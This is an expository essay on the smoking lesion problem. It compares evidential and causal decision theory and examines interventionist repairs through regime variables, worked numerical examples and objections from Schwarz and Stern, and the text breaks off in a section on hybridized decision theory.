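# Being a smoker and choosing to start smoking: can evidential decision theory be repaired by conditioning on the difference?

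## The smoking lesion problem and two readings of "I smoke"

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In this scenario, smoking and lung cancer are correlated because a congenital lesion tends to cause both, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent knows all this but does not know whether she has the lesion. She would enjoy smoking, and she very much wants to avoid cancer. The question is whether she should smoke.

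The usual answer is that she should smoke, because smoking has no effect on whether she has the lesion. But evidential decision theory (EDT), one of the two leading theories of rational choice, seems to imply that she shouldn't. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated using probabilities conditional on the act. This means she should do whatever she would be happiest to learn that she was going to do. Learning that she is going to smoke looks like terrible news, because most smokers in this scenario have the lesion. Under the rival rule, causal decision theory (CDT), expected utility is calculated from what the act would cause. Smoking would cause pleasure and no harm, so under CDT she should smoke.

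Defenders of EDT reply that when the agent makes up her mind, she learns something more specific than "I am a smoker", and that this more specific news may not be bad. Whether the reply works depends on exactly what she should condition on and whether she can condition on it.

### Where the problem came from

Wolfgang Schwarz recounts the history behind the smoking lesion problem in his textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, and tobacco companies, fearing for their profits, promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued publicly in the same decade that a genetic explanation remained open. Later evidence went against this hypothesis, and smoking does cause lung cancer, but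 the thought experiment assumes that the genetic explanation is true.

The companies assumed that people who believed the genetic story would carry on smoking. As Schwarz points out, EDT seems to imply that those people should quit anyway. EDT's recommendation is the same whether smoking is bad news because it causes cancer or because it reveals a gene.

Philosophers came to such cases through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent chooses between taking an opaque box alone and taking it together with a second box. A good predictor has already filled the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. EDT and CDT recommend different choices here. The classic statement of EDT is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the standard expositions of CDT are by Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), David Lewis (1981)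 and James Joyce (1999). Because Newcomb's problem is science fiction, one can dismiss what a theory recommends in it. A case about a gene with two effects is harder to dismiss, so philosophers took an interest in what they call medical Newcomb problems, of which the smoking lesion is the best known.

### Two formulas for expected utility

Both theories start from the same ingredients. The agent has credences, which are degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and she has utilities, numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome. Write P for her credences and U for her utilities. The evidential expected utility of an act A, with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, is

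EU_e(A) = U(O₁) · P(O₁ | A) + U(O₂) · P(O₂ | A) + …

P(O | A) is the conditional probability of O given A, which is the probability of O and A together divided by the probability of A. To find it, the agent sets aside every possibility in which she does not do A and works out what fraction of the remaining probability belongs to possibilities in which O occurs.

An example from Schwarz shows why an agent should use conditional probabilities. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing without studying is worth 5 to her, passing after studying 1, failing without studying −2 and failing after studying −8. If she treats passing as equally likely whether or not she studies, not studying scores higher however likely passing is. That is plainly a mistake, because she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. With those conditional credences,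 studying scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6. EDT and CDT agree here because studying is evidence that she will pass only because it helps her pass.

They disagree when an act is evidence for something it does nothing to produce. Causal expected utility has the same shape and a different probability:

EU_c(A) = U(O₁) · P(O₁ | do(A)) + U(O₂) · P(O₂ | do(A)) + …

P(O | do(A)) is the probability of O if the agent were to make A happen. Schwarz illustrates the contrast between two ways of supposing something with an example from history. Suppose that Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944. We know that Hitler never used any, so we infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Now suppose that Germany *had* acquired them. Then he would probably have used them. In the first case, we keep everything we know and look for a hidden explanation. In the second, we hold the past fixed up to the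 moment in question and work out what would have happened next. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT the second. An agent who supposes in the first way that she smokes will likewise look for an explanation and infer that she has the lesion.

Although EDT appears to do badly here, Schwarz lists three attractions that are decent reasons to look for a repair before rejecting it. First, EDT relies on conditional probability, which is well understood, rather than causation, which is not; Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. Second, on the standard theory of utility, an act's evidential expected utility is the act's desirability, so anyone who rejects EDT must hold that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts. Third, the calculations are often simpler.

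### Conditioning, intervening and screening off

Schwarz assigns numbers to the plain version of the smoking case. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. The evidential expected utility of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2, so EDT ranks abstaining first. For the causal calculation, let p be her credence that she will get cancer, which stays the same whatever she does. The expected utility of smoking is 1 − 10p and that of abstaining is −10p, so smoking is better by 1, the value of the pleasure, for every p.

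The two sums differ because two things can be correlated without either influencing the other. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) draws the case as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Arrows run from the gene to smoking and to cancer, but no arrow joins smoking and cancer. The gene is a common cause, meaning that it influences both the act and the outcome and so makes them correlated.

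An intervention on a variable sets its value from outside, so its usual causes no longer influence it. In the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable and fixing its value. A randomised trial is a familiar example. The blog post *Interventionist Decision Theory without Interventions* describes a trial whose participants take a drug because the experimenters pay them to. Outside the trial, the people who take the drug may be those who care most about their health, and they differ from others in many ways. Participants in the trial take it because they are paid, which has nothing to do with how health-conscious they are. If experimenters could assign people to smoke in the world of the lesion, the assigned smokers would have the lesion no more often than anybody else.

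Conditioning on whether someone has the gene also removes the misleading correlation, and it needs no intervention. One fact screens off two others from each other when, once we know it, neither of the two is evidence about the other. In Vassend's graph, the gene screens off smoking from cancer. Among people who have the gene, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people who lack it. If someone already knew whether she had the gene, smoking would give her no further evidence about whether she will get cancer, so EDT would recommend smoking.

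Vassend uses this to distinguish two kinds of evidential decision theory (EDT). The naive kind puts a correlation from an observational study straight into the expected utility formula. The sophisticated kind conditions, in effect, on whatever confounds act and outcome, and it gets the smoking case right. Below, "naive EDT" means EDT that takes the correlation in a population as the agent's own conditional probability, and "repaired EDT" means EDT that still maximizes conditional expected utility but conditions on more than the act alone. Our agent does not know whether she has the lesion, so she needs to condition on something else that she can observe.

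### A version in which smoking protects

The disagreement is sharper if smoking does some good. Keep the lesion as a common cause, and add that smoking slightly *lowers* the risk of cancer, for people with the lesion and for people without it. Write L for having the lesion, S for smoking and C for cancer, and suppose that:

- half the population has the lesion, so P(L) = 0.5;
- 80% of people with the lesion smoke and 20% of people without it do, so P(S | L) = 0.8 and P(S | not L) = 0.2;
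- with the lesion, the chance of cancer is 0.5 for smokers and 0.6 for non-smokers;
- without the lesion, it is 0.05 for smokers and 0.10 for non-smokers.

In a population of 1,000 that works out as follows.

| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 400 | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| No lesion | 100 | 5 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 205 | 500 | 100 |

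In each of the first two rows, smokers get cancer less often than non-smokers. In the bottom row they get it more often, at 41% against 20%. This is a Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation in a whole population reverses inside every subgroup. It arises here because most smokers have the lesion and most non-smokers don't.

Intervening on smoking gives different cancer rates. If everyone in the population had to smoke, the 500 people with the lesion would suffer 250 cancers and the other 500 would suffer 25, a rate of 27.5%. If nobody could smoke, the two groups would suffer 300 and 50 cancers, a rate of 35%.

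Suppose cancer has a utility of −100 and the pleasure of smoking +1. Naive EDT uses the observed frequencies, so smoking scores −41 + 1 = −40 and refraining scores −20. CDT uses the intervention figures, so smoking scores −27.5 + 1 = −26.5 and refraining scores −35. An agent who follows naive EDT therefore gives up both the pleasure of smoking and the protection it gives her against cancer, whereas in the plain version of the problem she lost only the pleasure.

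Where does the reversal come from? Write out the two probabilities of cancer for a smoker, and the answer is on the page:

P(C | S) = 0.5 × P(L | S) + 0.05 × P(not L | S) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.41

P(C | do(S)) = 0.5 × P(L) + 0.05 × P(not L) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.275

Both lines use the same risks, 0.5 and 0.05, and differ only in the weight on the lesion. Conditioning on smoking raises the probability of the lesion from 0.5 to 0.8, because 400 of the 500 smokers have it, while intervening leaves it at 0.5. For non-smokers, the probability is 0.2 under conditioning and 0.5 under intervention. Both shifts matter, because correcting the figure for smokers alone would raise the value of smoking only to −26.5, which is still below the −20 for refraining.

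Let w be the agent's credence that she has the lesion given that she smokes, and v her credence that she has it given that she refrains. Then smoking scores −4 − 45w and refraining scores −10 − 50v. Smoking wins whenever w and v are equal, but refraining wins if w is sufficiently greater than v. If the agent initially thinks she is equally likely to smoke or refrain, w and v must average 0.5, and the ranking flips when w reaches about 0.59 and v falls to about 0.41. So a fairly weak link between her choice and the lesion, much weaker than the 0.8 and 0.2 in the population, is enough to make EDT rank refraining first. A repair therefore has to remove most of the correlation.

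These numbers also show why naive EDT's verdict strikes people as perverse. Suppose a doctor knows from a scan whether the agent has the lesion. If she has it, smoking scores −49 and refraining −60. If she doesn't, smoking scores −4 and refraining −10. The doctor would advise her to smoke in either case, so the agent already knows what the advice would be. Schwarz presents an argument of this form about Newcomb's problem and traces it to Nozick.

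Brian Skyrms noted in 1982 that in Newcomb's problem an agent who follows EDT would pay to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. The naive theory has a similar result here. After a scan, the agent would smoke whatever the result, and before the scan she expects that to be worth −26.5 (assuming that agreeing to a scan is no evidence about the lesion). Without a scan she refrains and expects −20. She would therefore give up as much as 6.5 units of utility to avoid the scan, even though it is free and would lead her to smoke, which in this case lowers her risk of cancer.

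The same problem arises without lesions. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory*, a LessWrong discussion, replaces the cigarette with a vaccine. The infection rate is 25% among vaccinated people and 10% among the unvaccinated, so EDT seems to advise against vaccinating your child. But the vaccine cuts infections from 11% to 9% among heterosexuals, and from 40% to 30% among everyone else, the high-risk group. (The figures are slightly inconsistent, because subgroup rates of 11% and 40% imply an overall rate of at least 11% for the unvaccinated. The reversal can survive that correction.) About three quarters of the vaccinated people must be in the high-risk group for their rate to reach 25%. A parent's decision to vaccinate does not put the child in that group, and is hardly even evidence that the child belongs to it. The 25% rate describes the people who happened to get vaccinated,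 so it would be a strange estimate of this child's risk.

### Being a smoker and choosing to smoke

The vaccine case suggests that the smoking problem arises because "I smoke" has two readings. It can report a standing fact about a person, that she is one of the 500 smokers in the population. If a stranger tells you that he smokes and you know nothing else about him, you should be 80% confident that he has the lesion. But "I smoke" can also report that an agent who knows the statistics has just weighed her options and decided to start. What should she conclude about the lesion from her decision?

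The population figures do not settle this, because they do not record how the 400 smokers with the lesion came to smoke. Perhaps the lesion gave them a craving in their teens and they drifted into the habit without thinking. A decision reached by calculation would then have a different history from theirs, and it may be little or no evidence of the lesion. Or perhaps the lesion affects deliberation itself and makes even careful people more likely to smoke. Her decision could then be as good a sign of the lesion as anyone else's habit, and the figure of 0.8 might be right for her too. The usual statement of the problem does not specify how the lesion leads to smoking, and much of the disagreement about the problem comes from people making different assumptions about this.

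EDT uses the agent's own credence in cancer given her act, and she should base that credence on everything she knows, including how she came to be choosing. EDT itself does not require her to use 0.8. Naive EDT makes the extra assumption that "80% of smokers have the lesion" implies "if I decide to smoke, there is an 80% chance that I have it".

Critics accept the diagnosis but judge EDT more harshly for it. One of them, arguing online about the version in which smoking is protective, objected that EDT has no built-in way to distinguish being a smoker from choosing to start smoking. Someone who understands the difference can fudge the inputs to get the right answer, but she has to keep making the effort, and nothing in the theory alerts her if she forgets. The critic added that with CDT she at least has to think about causes before she can compute anything. A defender of EDT replied that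 confusing correlation with causation is a mistake about the world. An agent who makes it has the wrong credences, and any decision theory will give wrong answers with wrong credences.

The complaint conflates two claims. One is about whether EDT can be repaired by having the agent condition on something besides the bare act, so that w and v are close enough for smoking to score higher than refraining. In a thin sense, it obviously can. If her credences w and v are both 0.5, EDT scores smoking at −26.5 and refraining at −35, exactly as CDT does. But a defender of EDT needs a reason for her to have those credences that starts from what she knows about herself and isn't simply copied from the causal calculation.

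The other claim concerns the drawbacks of a repair. Vassend observes that if evidential and causal theorists may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between the two theories vanishes. He also holds that a complete theory should capture *why* one act is more rational than another, not just give the right verdict. A repair might therefore produce the right ranking and still be unattractive to the evidentialist. It might tacitly rely on the causal knowledge that EDT was meant to do without, require more self-knowledge than people have, or change the theory's verdict in Newcomb's problem, which many of its defenders think was right. The most direct repair adds the missing distinction to the agent's credences, as a variable that records whether an act arose in the usual way or came from an intervention.

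## Adding a variable that records whether the act was an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theorists is about what an agent conditions on. She can condition on an event, such as her smoking, or on an action that brings the event about. Either way, she uses EDT's formula for expected utility. They propose that, in the lesion case, an agent who chooses to smoke should condition on the intervention that makes her smoke, which gives her the same probabilities of cancer as CDT.

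EDT can only condition on something the agent assigns a probability to, so the proposal needs a variable that records whether the act was an intervention.

### The regime variable

Take the version of the problem in which smoking protects, and add a variable F to its causal graph, with a single arrow from F to smoking. If F is "idle", people come to smoke or refrain in the usual way, and the lesion has its usual influence. If F is "set to smoke", the agent smokes whether or not she has the lesion. If F is "set to refrain", she refrains whether or not she has it. F is a regime variable, meaning that its value records how the act came about. The probability of smoking now depends on both F and the lesion:

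| Probability of smoking | F = idle | F = set to smoke | F = set to refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Without the lesion | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The "idle" column repeats the population figures. In each of the other columns the two rows are equal, so in those cases the lesion makes no difference to whether she smokes. Nothing else in the model changes.

Suppose the agent conditions on F = set to smoke. Her probability of cancer is

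P(C | F = set to smoke) = 0.5 × P(L | F = set to smoke) + 0.05 × P(not L | F = set to smoke)

If F is no evidence about the lesion, both weights are 0.5 and the result is 0.275. Suppose instead that she conditions on smoking with F idle. That puts her among the population's ordinary smokers, so the probability of the lesion is 0.8 and the probability of cancer is 0.41, as before. With the utilities unchanged, the scores are:

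| She conditions on | Probability of lesion | Probability of cancer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = set to smoke | 0.5 | 27.5% | −26.5 |
| F = set to refrain | 0.5 | 35% | −35 |
| smoking, F = idle | 0.8 | 41% | −40 |
| refraining, F = idle | 0.2 | 20% | −20 |

All four rows come from one probability distribution by ordinary conditioning. According to EDT, the agent should smoke if her options are the two interventions, and refrain if her options are smoking and refraining with F idle. This answers the complaint that EDT cannot distinguish being a smoker from choosing to start, because the agent's probabilities can represent that distinction.

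### Why the intervention is no evidence about the lesion

The 27.5% figure depends on F and the lesion being independent. In *The Chances of Choices*, the philosopher Reuben Stern reconstructs the argument for their independence, which rests on the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom of causal modelling. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects, direct or indirect, can give us further evidence about it. F has no causes in the graph, and the lesion is not one of its effects, so the two are independent.

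We can also check this by looking at the paths between F and the lesion. Under the condition, two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or we have conditioned on a common effect. F and the lesion are connected only through their common effects, smoking and cancer, so they are independent as long as we know nothing about either effect. Once we learn that someone smokes, F changes how strongly that indicates the lesion. A smoker with F idle has the lesion with probability 0.8, whereas a smoker whom an experimenter assigned to smoke has it with probability 0.5.

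The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, an entry by Christopher Hitchcock, describes two views on why to accept the condition. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal graphs, treats it as a theorem about systems in which each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. A variable's error term stands for every influence on it that the graph leaves out. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat the condition more as an empirical claim, partly because randomised trials rely on it. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, and the people who get it recover more often, we conclude that the drug helps. That inference assumes that the coin toss would be independent of recovery if the drug did nothing.

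The condition is known to fail for certain pairs of quantum particles, for variables that overlap in meaning, and for variables that are too coarse. Nancy Cartwright has argued that it can also fail in irreducibly chancy systems. Coarseness could matter here. If "has the lesion" covers both mild and severe lesions, smoking with F idle may be evidence about severity even among people who all have the lesion. But an intervention independent of the lesion's severity avoids that problem too.

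A more serious worry is that by drawing F with no arrow pointing into it, we have assumed that the lesion has no influence on whether someone intervenes. Applying the condition only derives a consequence of that assumption. The assumption is safe if an experimenter's coin toss determines F. But if F stands for the agent's own choice, and the lesion makes people more likely to choose to smoke, the graph needs an arrow from the lesion to F, and 27.5% is wrong.

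### The statistician's version

The statistician Philip Dawid built an approach to causal inference around variables of this kind, which he calls regime indicators. *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey of rival frameworks, describes his approach as defining causality through conditional independence among decisions, observations and consequences. The approach requires no counterfactuals and no structural equations (equations that determine each variable's value from the values of its causes).

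For the lesion, Dawid's approach assumes that the lesion is equally common in all three regimes and that people with the same smoking and lesion status have the same risk of cancer in all three. The second assumption may fail. If habitual smokers smoke for forty years and participants in a trial smoke for six months, their risks will differ even if all of them have the lesion. When both assumptions hold, a statistician who has data only from the idle regime can use the frequency of the lesion and the cancer risk for each combination of smoking and lesion status to calculate what would happen under the other two regimes.

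Dawid's indicator F labels which of three distributions applies. It has no probability of its own, and the three distributions need not belong to a single probability space. This suits an experimenter who picks the regime and then predicts the results, but it suits EDT less well. In Jeffrey's version of EDT, the agent has one set of credences that covers her own acts along with everything else, and she conditions on an act as she would on any other event. So an evidentialist has to treat F as uncertain and give each of its values a probability.

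### Is do(S) something one can condition on?

Hitchcock warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the usual notation, P(C | do(S)), is misleading because it looks like a conditional probability, although do(S) is not an event in the original probability space. In the original lesion problem, that space has eight possibilities, one for each combination of lesion or no lesion, smoking or refraining, and cancer or no cancer. "She smokes" picks out four of them, but "something outside the usual causes made her smoke" does not pick out any particular set, so there is nothing to condition on.

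Getting P(C | do(S)) from the original space requires changing the distribution. The Causal Markov Condition lets us write the probability of each combination as a product, P(L) × P(S | L) × P(C | S, L). Intervening to make her smoke replaces the middle factor with 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. One could argue that an agent who uses this new distribution is no longer following EDT, since EDT uses the credences she already has.

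Franz Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that she can reach the new distribution by conditioning after all. If she learns only that she smokes, she should condition on that. But if she learns that someone has *made* it true that she smokes, she should condition on this stronger claim. Huber reads the stronger claim as including that the intervention left the background facts unchanged. So she conditions on smoking together with each possible state of the background, then averages the results using the probabilities those states had beforehand. In our case the relevant background fact is the lesion, and averaging a smoker's risks with and without it, each weighted by one half, gives 0.275 again.

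That procedure has two steps, though, and the averaging step resets the weights to 0.5 when ordinary conditioning would have moved them to 0.8. Calling the procedure "conditioning" doesn't explain why the weights should stay put. If the background facts completely settle whether she smokes, the procedure also requires the probability of cancer given that she smokes *and* has a background that makes her refrain. That combination has probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Huber notes the problem and assumes that whatever solves it for other formulas about interventions will solve it here.

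An earlier note, Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, uses a larger space of possibilities. It gives positive probability to every combination of values, including combinations that break the model's equations, such as a person whose background would normally make her refrain but who smokes anyway. An intervention to make her smoke then corresponds to a set of possibilities with positive probability, so she can condition on it directly. Doing so is guaranteed to give the right answer only if each background is as likely given the intervention as it was beforehand. Huber states an equality of this kind as a feature of the setup, but it does not follow from giving every possibility positive probability. One could assign the probabilities so that people with the lesion are far more likely than people without it to smoke in violation of the equations.

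*Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) makes an assumption of this sort explicit. Pearl holds that mechanisms are autonomous, meaning that an outside change to one equation leaves the others unchanged. The paper represents this by treating the equations as independent of one another in a suitable space. The corresponding assumption in the model with F is that F is independent of the lesion.

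Hitchcock and Huber can therefore both be right. In the eight-possibility space, do(S) is not an event. Adding F makes 24 possibilities, some of them with probability zero, and there "F = set to smoke" is an ordinary event that an evidentialist can condition on. (The larger space is also harder to store and to learn.) The mathematics doesn't settle whether a deliberating agent's credences should take this form. Huber concludes that causal decision theory, as Glymour and Meek formulate it, is a form of EDT in which the agent respects her total evidence, since that evidence often includes the fact that she brings about the act all by herself. The word "often" matters because an agent who doesn't bring about the act all by herself has no such evidence.

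### One rule and two pictures of a decision

In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek conclude that causal and evidential decision theorists agree that everyone should maximize conditional expected utility. On their view, the two sides disagree about the causal process at work when someone decides, not about any principle of rational choice. The causal decision theorist thinks that an intervention occurs, and the evidential decision theorist thinks that none does. In the lesion problem, the causal decision theorist therefore calculates an expected utility of −26.5 for smoking and −35 for refraining, and smokes. The evidential decision theorist calculates −40 for smoking and −20 for refraining, and refrains.

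This makes the dispute seem much easier to resolve, because it becomes partly a question about how decisions work. But as Stern (2019) points out, Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether an agent should think of herself as intervening. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) is less neutral. It takes up their conclusion that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions and extends it to stranger cases with crystal balls and time travellers.

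Hitchcock's encyclopedia entry has an example in which the repair works well. On 20% of days Cheryl has a potassium deficiency, which raises both her probability of eating a banana and her probability of getting a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 if she conditions on eating the banana and about 0.12 if she conditions on not eating it, so naive EDT scores eating at about −12 and abstaining at about −2.4. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.26 either way. Eating then scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat the banana.

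Cheryl has no noticeable craving for bananas and grabs whatever is at hand on her way to work. The intervention repair requires her only to know that she is intervening, so it can apply to her where a repair that relied on her feeling the effects of the deficiency could not. If she knows this, Hitchcock says, she will not believe that the arrow from the deficiency to the banana applies to her today. Her conditional probabilities will then equal her post-intervention probabilities, and EDT and CDT will agree. He suggests that Huw Price's 1986 defence of EDT could be read this way. The argument depends on a deliberating agent having a principled reason to believe that she is intervening.

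### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz's 2017 blog post *Interventionist Decision Theory without Interventions*, the source of the earlier drug trial example, is mainly an attack on Glymour and Meek's proposal. Schwarz starts by observing that "intervention" is a technical term. An intervention requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the model. We naturally assume that someone who has a real choice can intervene on what she does, but there may be no such cause.

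Schwarz's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's dispositions fully determine whether she takes one box or two. The predictor still makes mistakes, but only because its evidence about those dispositions is imperfect. The choice has no independent cause, so an intervention on it isn't possible. Schwarz argues that the agent still faces a decision, just as a robot does when its program fully determines its behaviour. A decision theory shouldn't require its users to have a kind of freedom that hardly anyone thinks robots have and that may not make sense.

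An interventionist can reply, as Stern describes, that choices without an independent cause aren't genuine choices, and that an agent should choose as if she were intervening because the norms of choice only apply if she is. This reply is consistent, but it has the strange result that the agent in Schwarz's example can be certain she isn't making a genuine choice and still have to do something about the boxes. One could instead say that do(S) is a hypothetical change to the model and needn't correspond to anything that could happen. That keeps the 27.5% figure but gives up the claim that the agent gets it by conditioning on an event, which was the reason for introducing F.

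Schwarz also considers cases in which the act has an independent cause, but of the wrong sort. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of her dispositions, so they count as interventions. But they have nothing to do with her beliefs or desires, and she cannot control them. If she conditions on them, she works out what to expect if her arm twitches, which is no guide to what she should choose.

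The natural reply is to stipulate that F represents the agent's own decision and not some twitch, and this is surely what Glymour and Meek need. But F must then be both the agent's decision and independent of the lesion. A twitch is clearly independent of the lesion but isn't a decision. We can't just stipulate that her decision is independent of the lesion too, since the original puzzle was about whether it is.

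The last of Schwarz's objections, which he credits to Stern, applies even if the agent is certain that she is intervening, when she doesn't know the objective chances. Schwarz supposes that she divides her credence equally between two hypotheses. On one, an intervention and a particular outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. On both, the intervention and the outcome are independent. Her credence in the outcome is 0.5. But the intervention is evidence for the hypothesis with the high chances, so conditional on the intervention her credence in the outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The intervention and the outcome are therefore correlated in her credences, even though she knows they are causally unconnected.

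This brings back the original problem when applied to the lesion. Suppose she is certain that F isn't idle, and thinks it equally likely that the lesion and "set to smoke" both have a chance of 0.9 or that both have a chance of 0.1. She still gives the lesion a probability of 0.5, but this rises to 0.82 given that she sets herself to smoke and falls to 0.18 given that she sets herself to refrain. Smoking then scores −4 − 45 × 0.82 = −40.9 and refraining scores −10 − 50 × 0.18 = −19, which is slightly worse for smoking than naive EDT. Refraining still comes out slightly ahead with less extreme chances of 0.72 and 0.28.

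This worry arises only if the agent thinks that lesions and interventions to smoke are either both common or both rare. The usual statement of the smoking problem gives no reason to think so, but the definition of an intervention allows it. Glymour and Meek therefore cannot claim that conditioning on interventions always gives the causal verdict.

There are several ways to respond. One is to have the agent keep the two hypotheses apart and not merge them into a single credence; each one on its own makes the lesion independent of her intervention. Another is to require that the chance of choosing each option is the same on every hypothesis, so that her choice cannot be evidence about which hypothesis is true. Stern has defended a requirement of this kind. In an earlier paper, he changed the formula instead:

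EU(A) = Σ P(K) × [expected utility of do(A) if K is true]

Here K ranges over the hypotheses about the causal set-up and its chances, and the agent weights each hypothesis by her credence in it *before* she supposes that she acts. In the example, smoking scores −44.5 and refraining −55 under the hypothesis with the high chances. Under the hypothesis with the low chances, they score −8.5 and −15. The averages are −26.5 and −35, the same as CDT's earlier figures.

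This works, but it is no longer EDT, because the agent ignores the evidence that her act provides about K. Huber points out another drawback, which is that the recommendation can depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Smoking scores −40.9 if she treats the two hypotheses above as one and −26.5 if she separates them. EDT's formula gives the same result however she divides the possibilities.

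Schwarz goes further and argues that this change makes interventions unnecessary. If each hypothesis specifies whether she has the lesion, which was fixed long before she chose, then ordinary smoking is the better option under either hypothesis, as it was for the doctor with the scan. She never has to condition on an intervention. The result is essentially the version of CDT that Lewis and Skyrms had already proposed. An interventionist could reply that this only works if the agent's hypotheses cover every common cause of smoking and cancer, whereas treating her act as an intervention would protect her against common causes she hasn't thought of. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help defenders of EDT if they have to accept Stern's formula to get it.

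### What she has to know beforehand

Even when the repair works, the agent can't derive it from the population statistics alone. Suppose smoking causes the lesion, rather than the lesion being congenital, and it develops in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Every cell in the table of 1,000 people would be the same, including the number of cancers. But making everyone smoke would now give a cancer rate of 41%, and making everyone refrain would give 20%. Under both theories, she should refrain. The two cases differ only in whether the lesion causes smoking or smoking causes the lesion, and the table can't be used to determine which.

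So she needs a causal graph before she can fill in her probabilities for F. Huber claims that his formula needs no full graph, only a division of the variables into those explained within the model and those taken as given. This requires less, but putting the lesion among the givens already implies that smoking doesn't cause it, which is a real concession for an evidentialist who hoped to do without causation. She could avoid it if experimenters had run a randomised trial in the world of the lesion. She could then get 27.5% by counting the cancers among people assigned to smoke, without knowing that the lesion exists. She would only have to believe that her own choice is like one of those assignments.

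She also needs to know which value of F applies to her. If she isn't sure, she can condition only on smoking or refraining, and the answer depends on how confident she is that she is intervening. Let q be that credence, and suppose that, if she is intervening, she is equally likely to smoke or refrain. The probability of the lesion is then 0.8 − 0.3q if she smokes and 0.2 + 0.3q if she refrains. Smoking scores −40 + 13.5q and refraining scores −20 − 15q, so smoking scores higher only if q is greater than about 0.70. She can't get that confidence from the records, because F was idle for all 1,000 people in them. She would have to get it from what she knows about her own deliberation.

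## When an agent may count her own choice as an intervention

The threshold of about 0.70 for q, the agent's credence that she is intervening, depends on the utilities and on the assumption that smoking and refraining are equally likely whether or not she is intervening. The threshold is higher in the plain version of the problem, where smoking gives pleasure but no protection. With Schwarz's utilities for that version, smoking is better by 1 if she is intervening and refraining is better by 5 if she isn't, so q must exceed 0.83.

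The result also depends on how likely the two acts are assumed to be. Suppose that 90% of people who intervene choose to smoke. Refraining is then evidence that she is an ordinary non-smoker rather than an intervener, and most ordinary non-smokers lack the lesion. Both acts become better news, but refraining improves more, and in the protective version q must now exceed about 0.84. The supposition isn't far-fetched, because people who are sure they are intervening have good reason to smoke.

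### What would justify a high credence

The population table might seem to contain a hint about q, because a fifth of the people with the lesion refrain from smoking and a fifth of the people without it smoke. If the lesion doesn't fully determine what people do, perhaps their deliberation determines the rest.

This doesn't follow, as Stern shows with a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor is right 95% of the time and goes wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent has no control over the air pressure, so she should be certain that she isn't intervening, even though the predictor is fallible. The exceptions in the smoking table could likewise come from the price of cigarettes or from strict parents rather than from anybody's reasoning.

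In another of Stern's examples, 100 people face Newcomb's problem, and ten of them have temporarily acquired libertarian free will, the power to make choices that nothing earlier determines. None of the ten knows that she has it, so each of the 100 should be 10% confident that she is intervening. If the agent in the lesion problem has the same credence (q = 0.1), smoking scores −38.65 and refraining scores −21.5, so she should refrain.

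Sometimes, though, an agent can be nearly certain that her choice is an intervention. Stern imagines Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for her zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is a sign of fatigue. But Moriah is going to use dye, and she reasonably believes that her iron levels have nothing to do with her intention to use it. It would be silly for her to go without the dye for fear of being tired.

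Moriah is confident because she knows where her intention came from. The smoker in the lesion problem doesn't know where hers came from. She has heard only that the lesion tends to cause smoking, and it may well do so by influencing what people intend.

### Why Stern rejects the simple mixture

The calculation behind the 0.70 threshold uses what looks like the natural rule for an agent who is unsure whether she is intervening:

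EU(A) = q × [expected utility given an intervention to do A] + (1 − q) × [expected utility given A]

Stern calls this hybridized decision theory and argues that it fails once an act has more than one cause. Suppose that children who are weirdly obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and to be ostracized at school. Moriah doesn't know whether she has this obsession. If she does, it may be why she wants the costume, so she can't be certain that she is intervening. She remains certain that her iron levels don't influence that wish.

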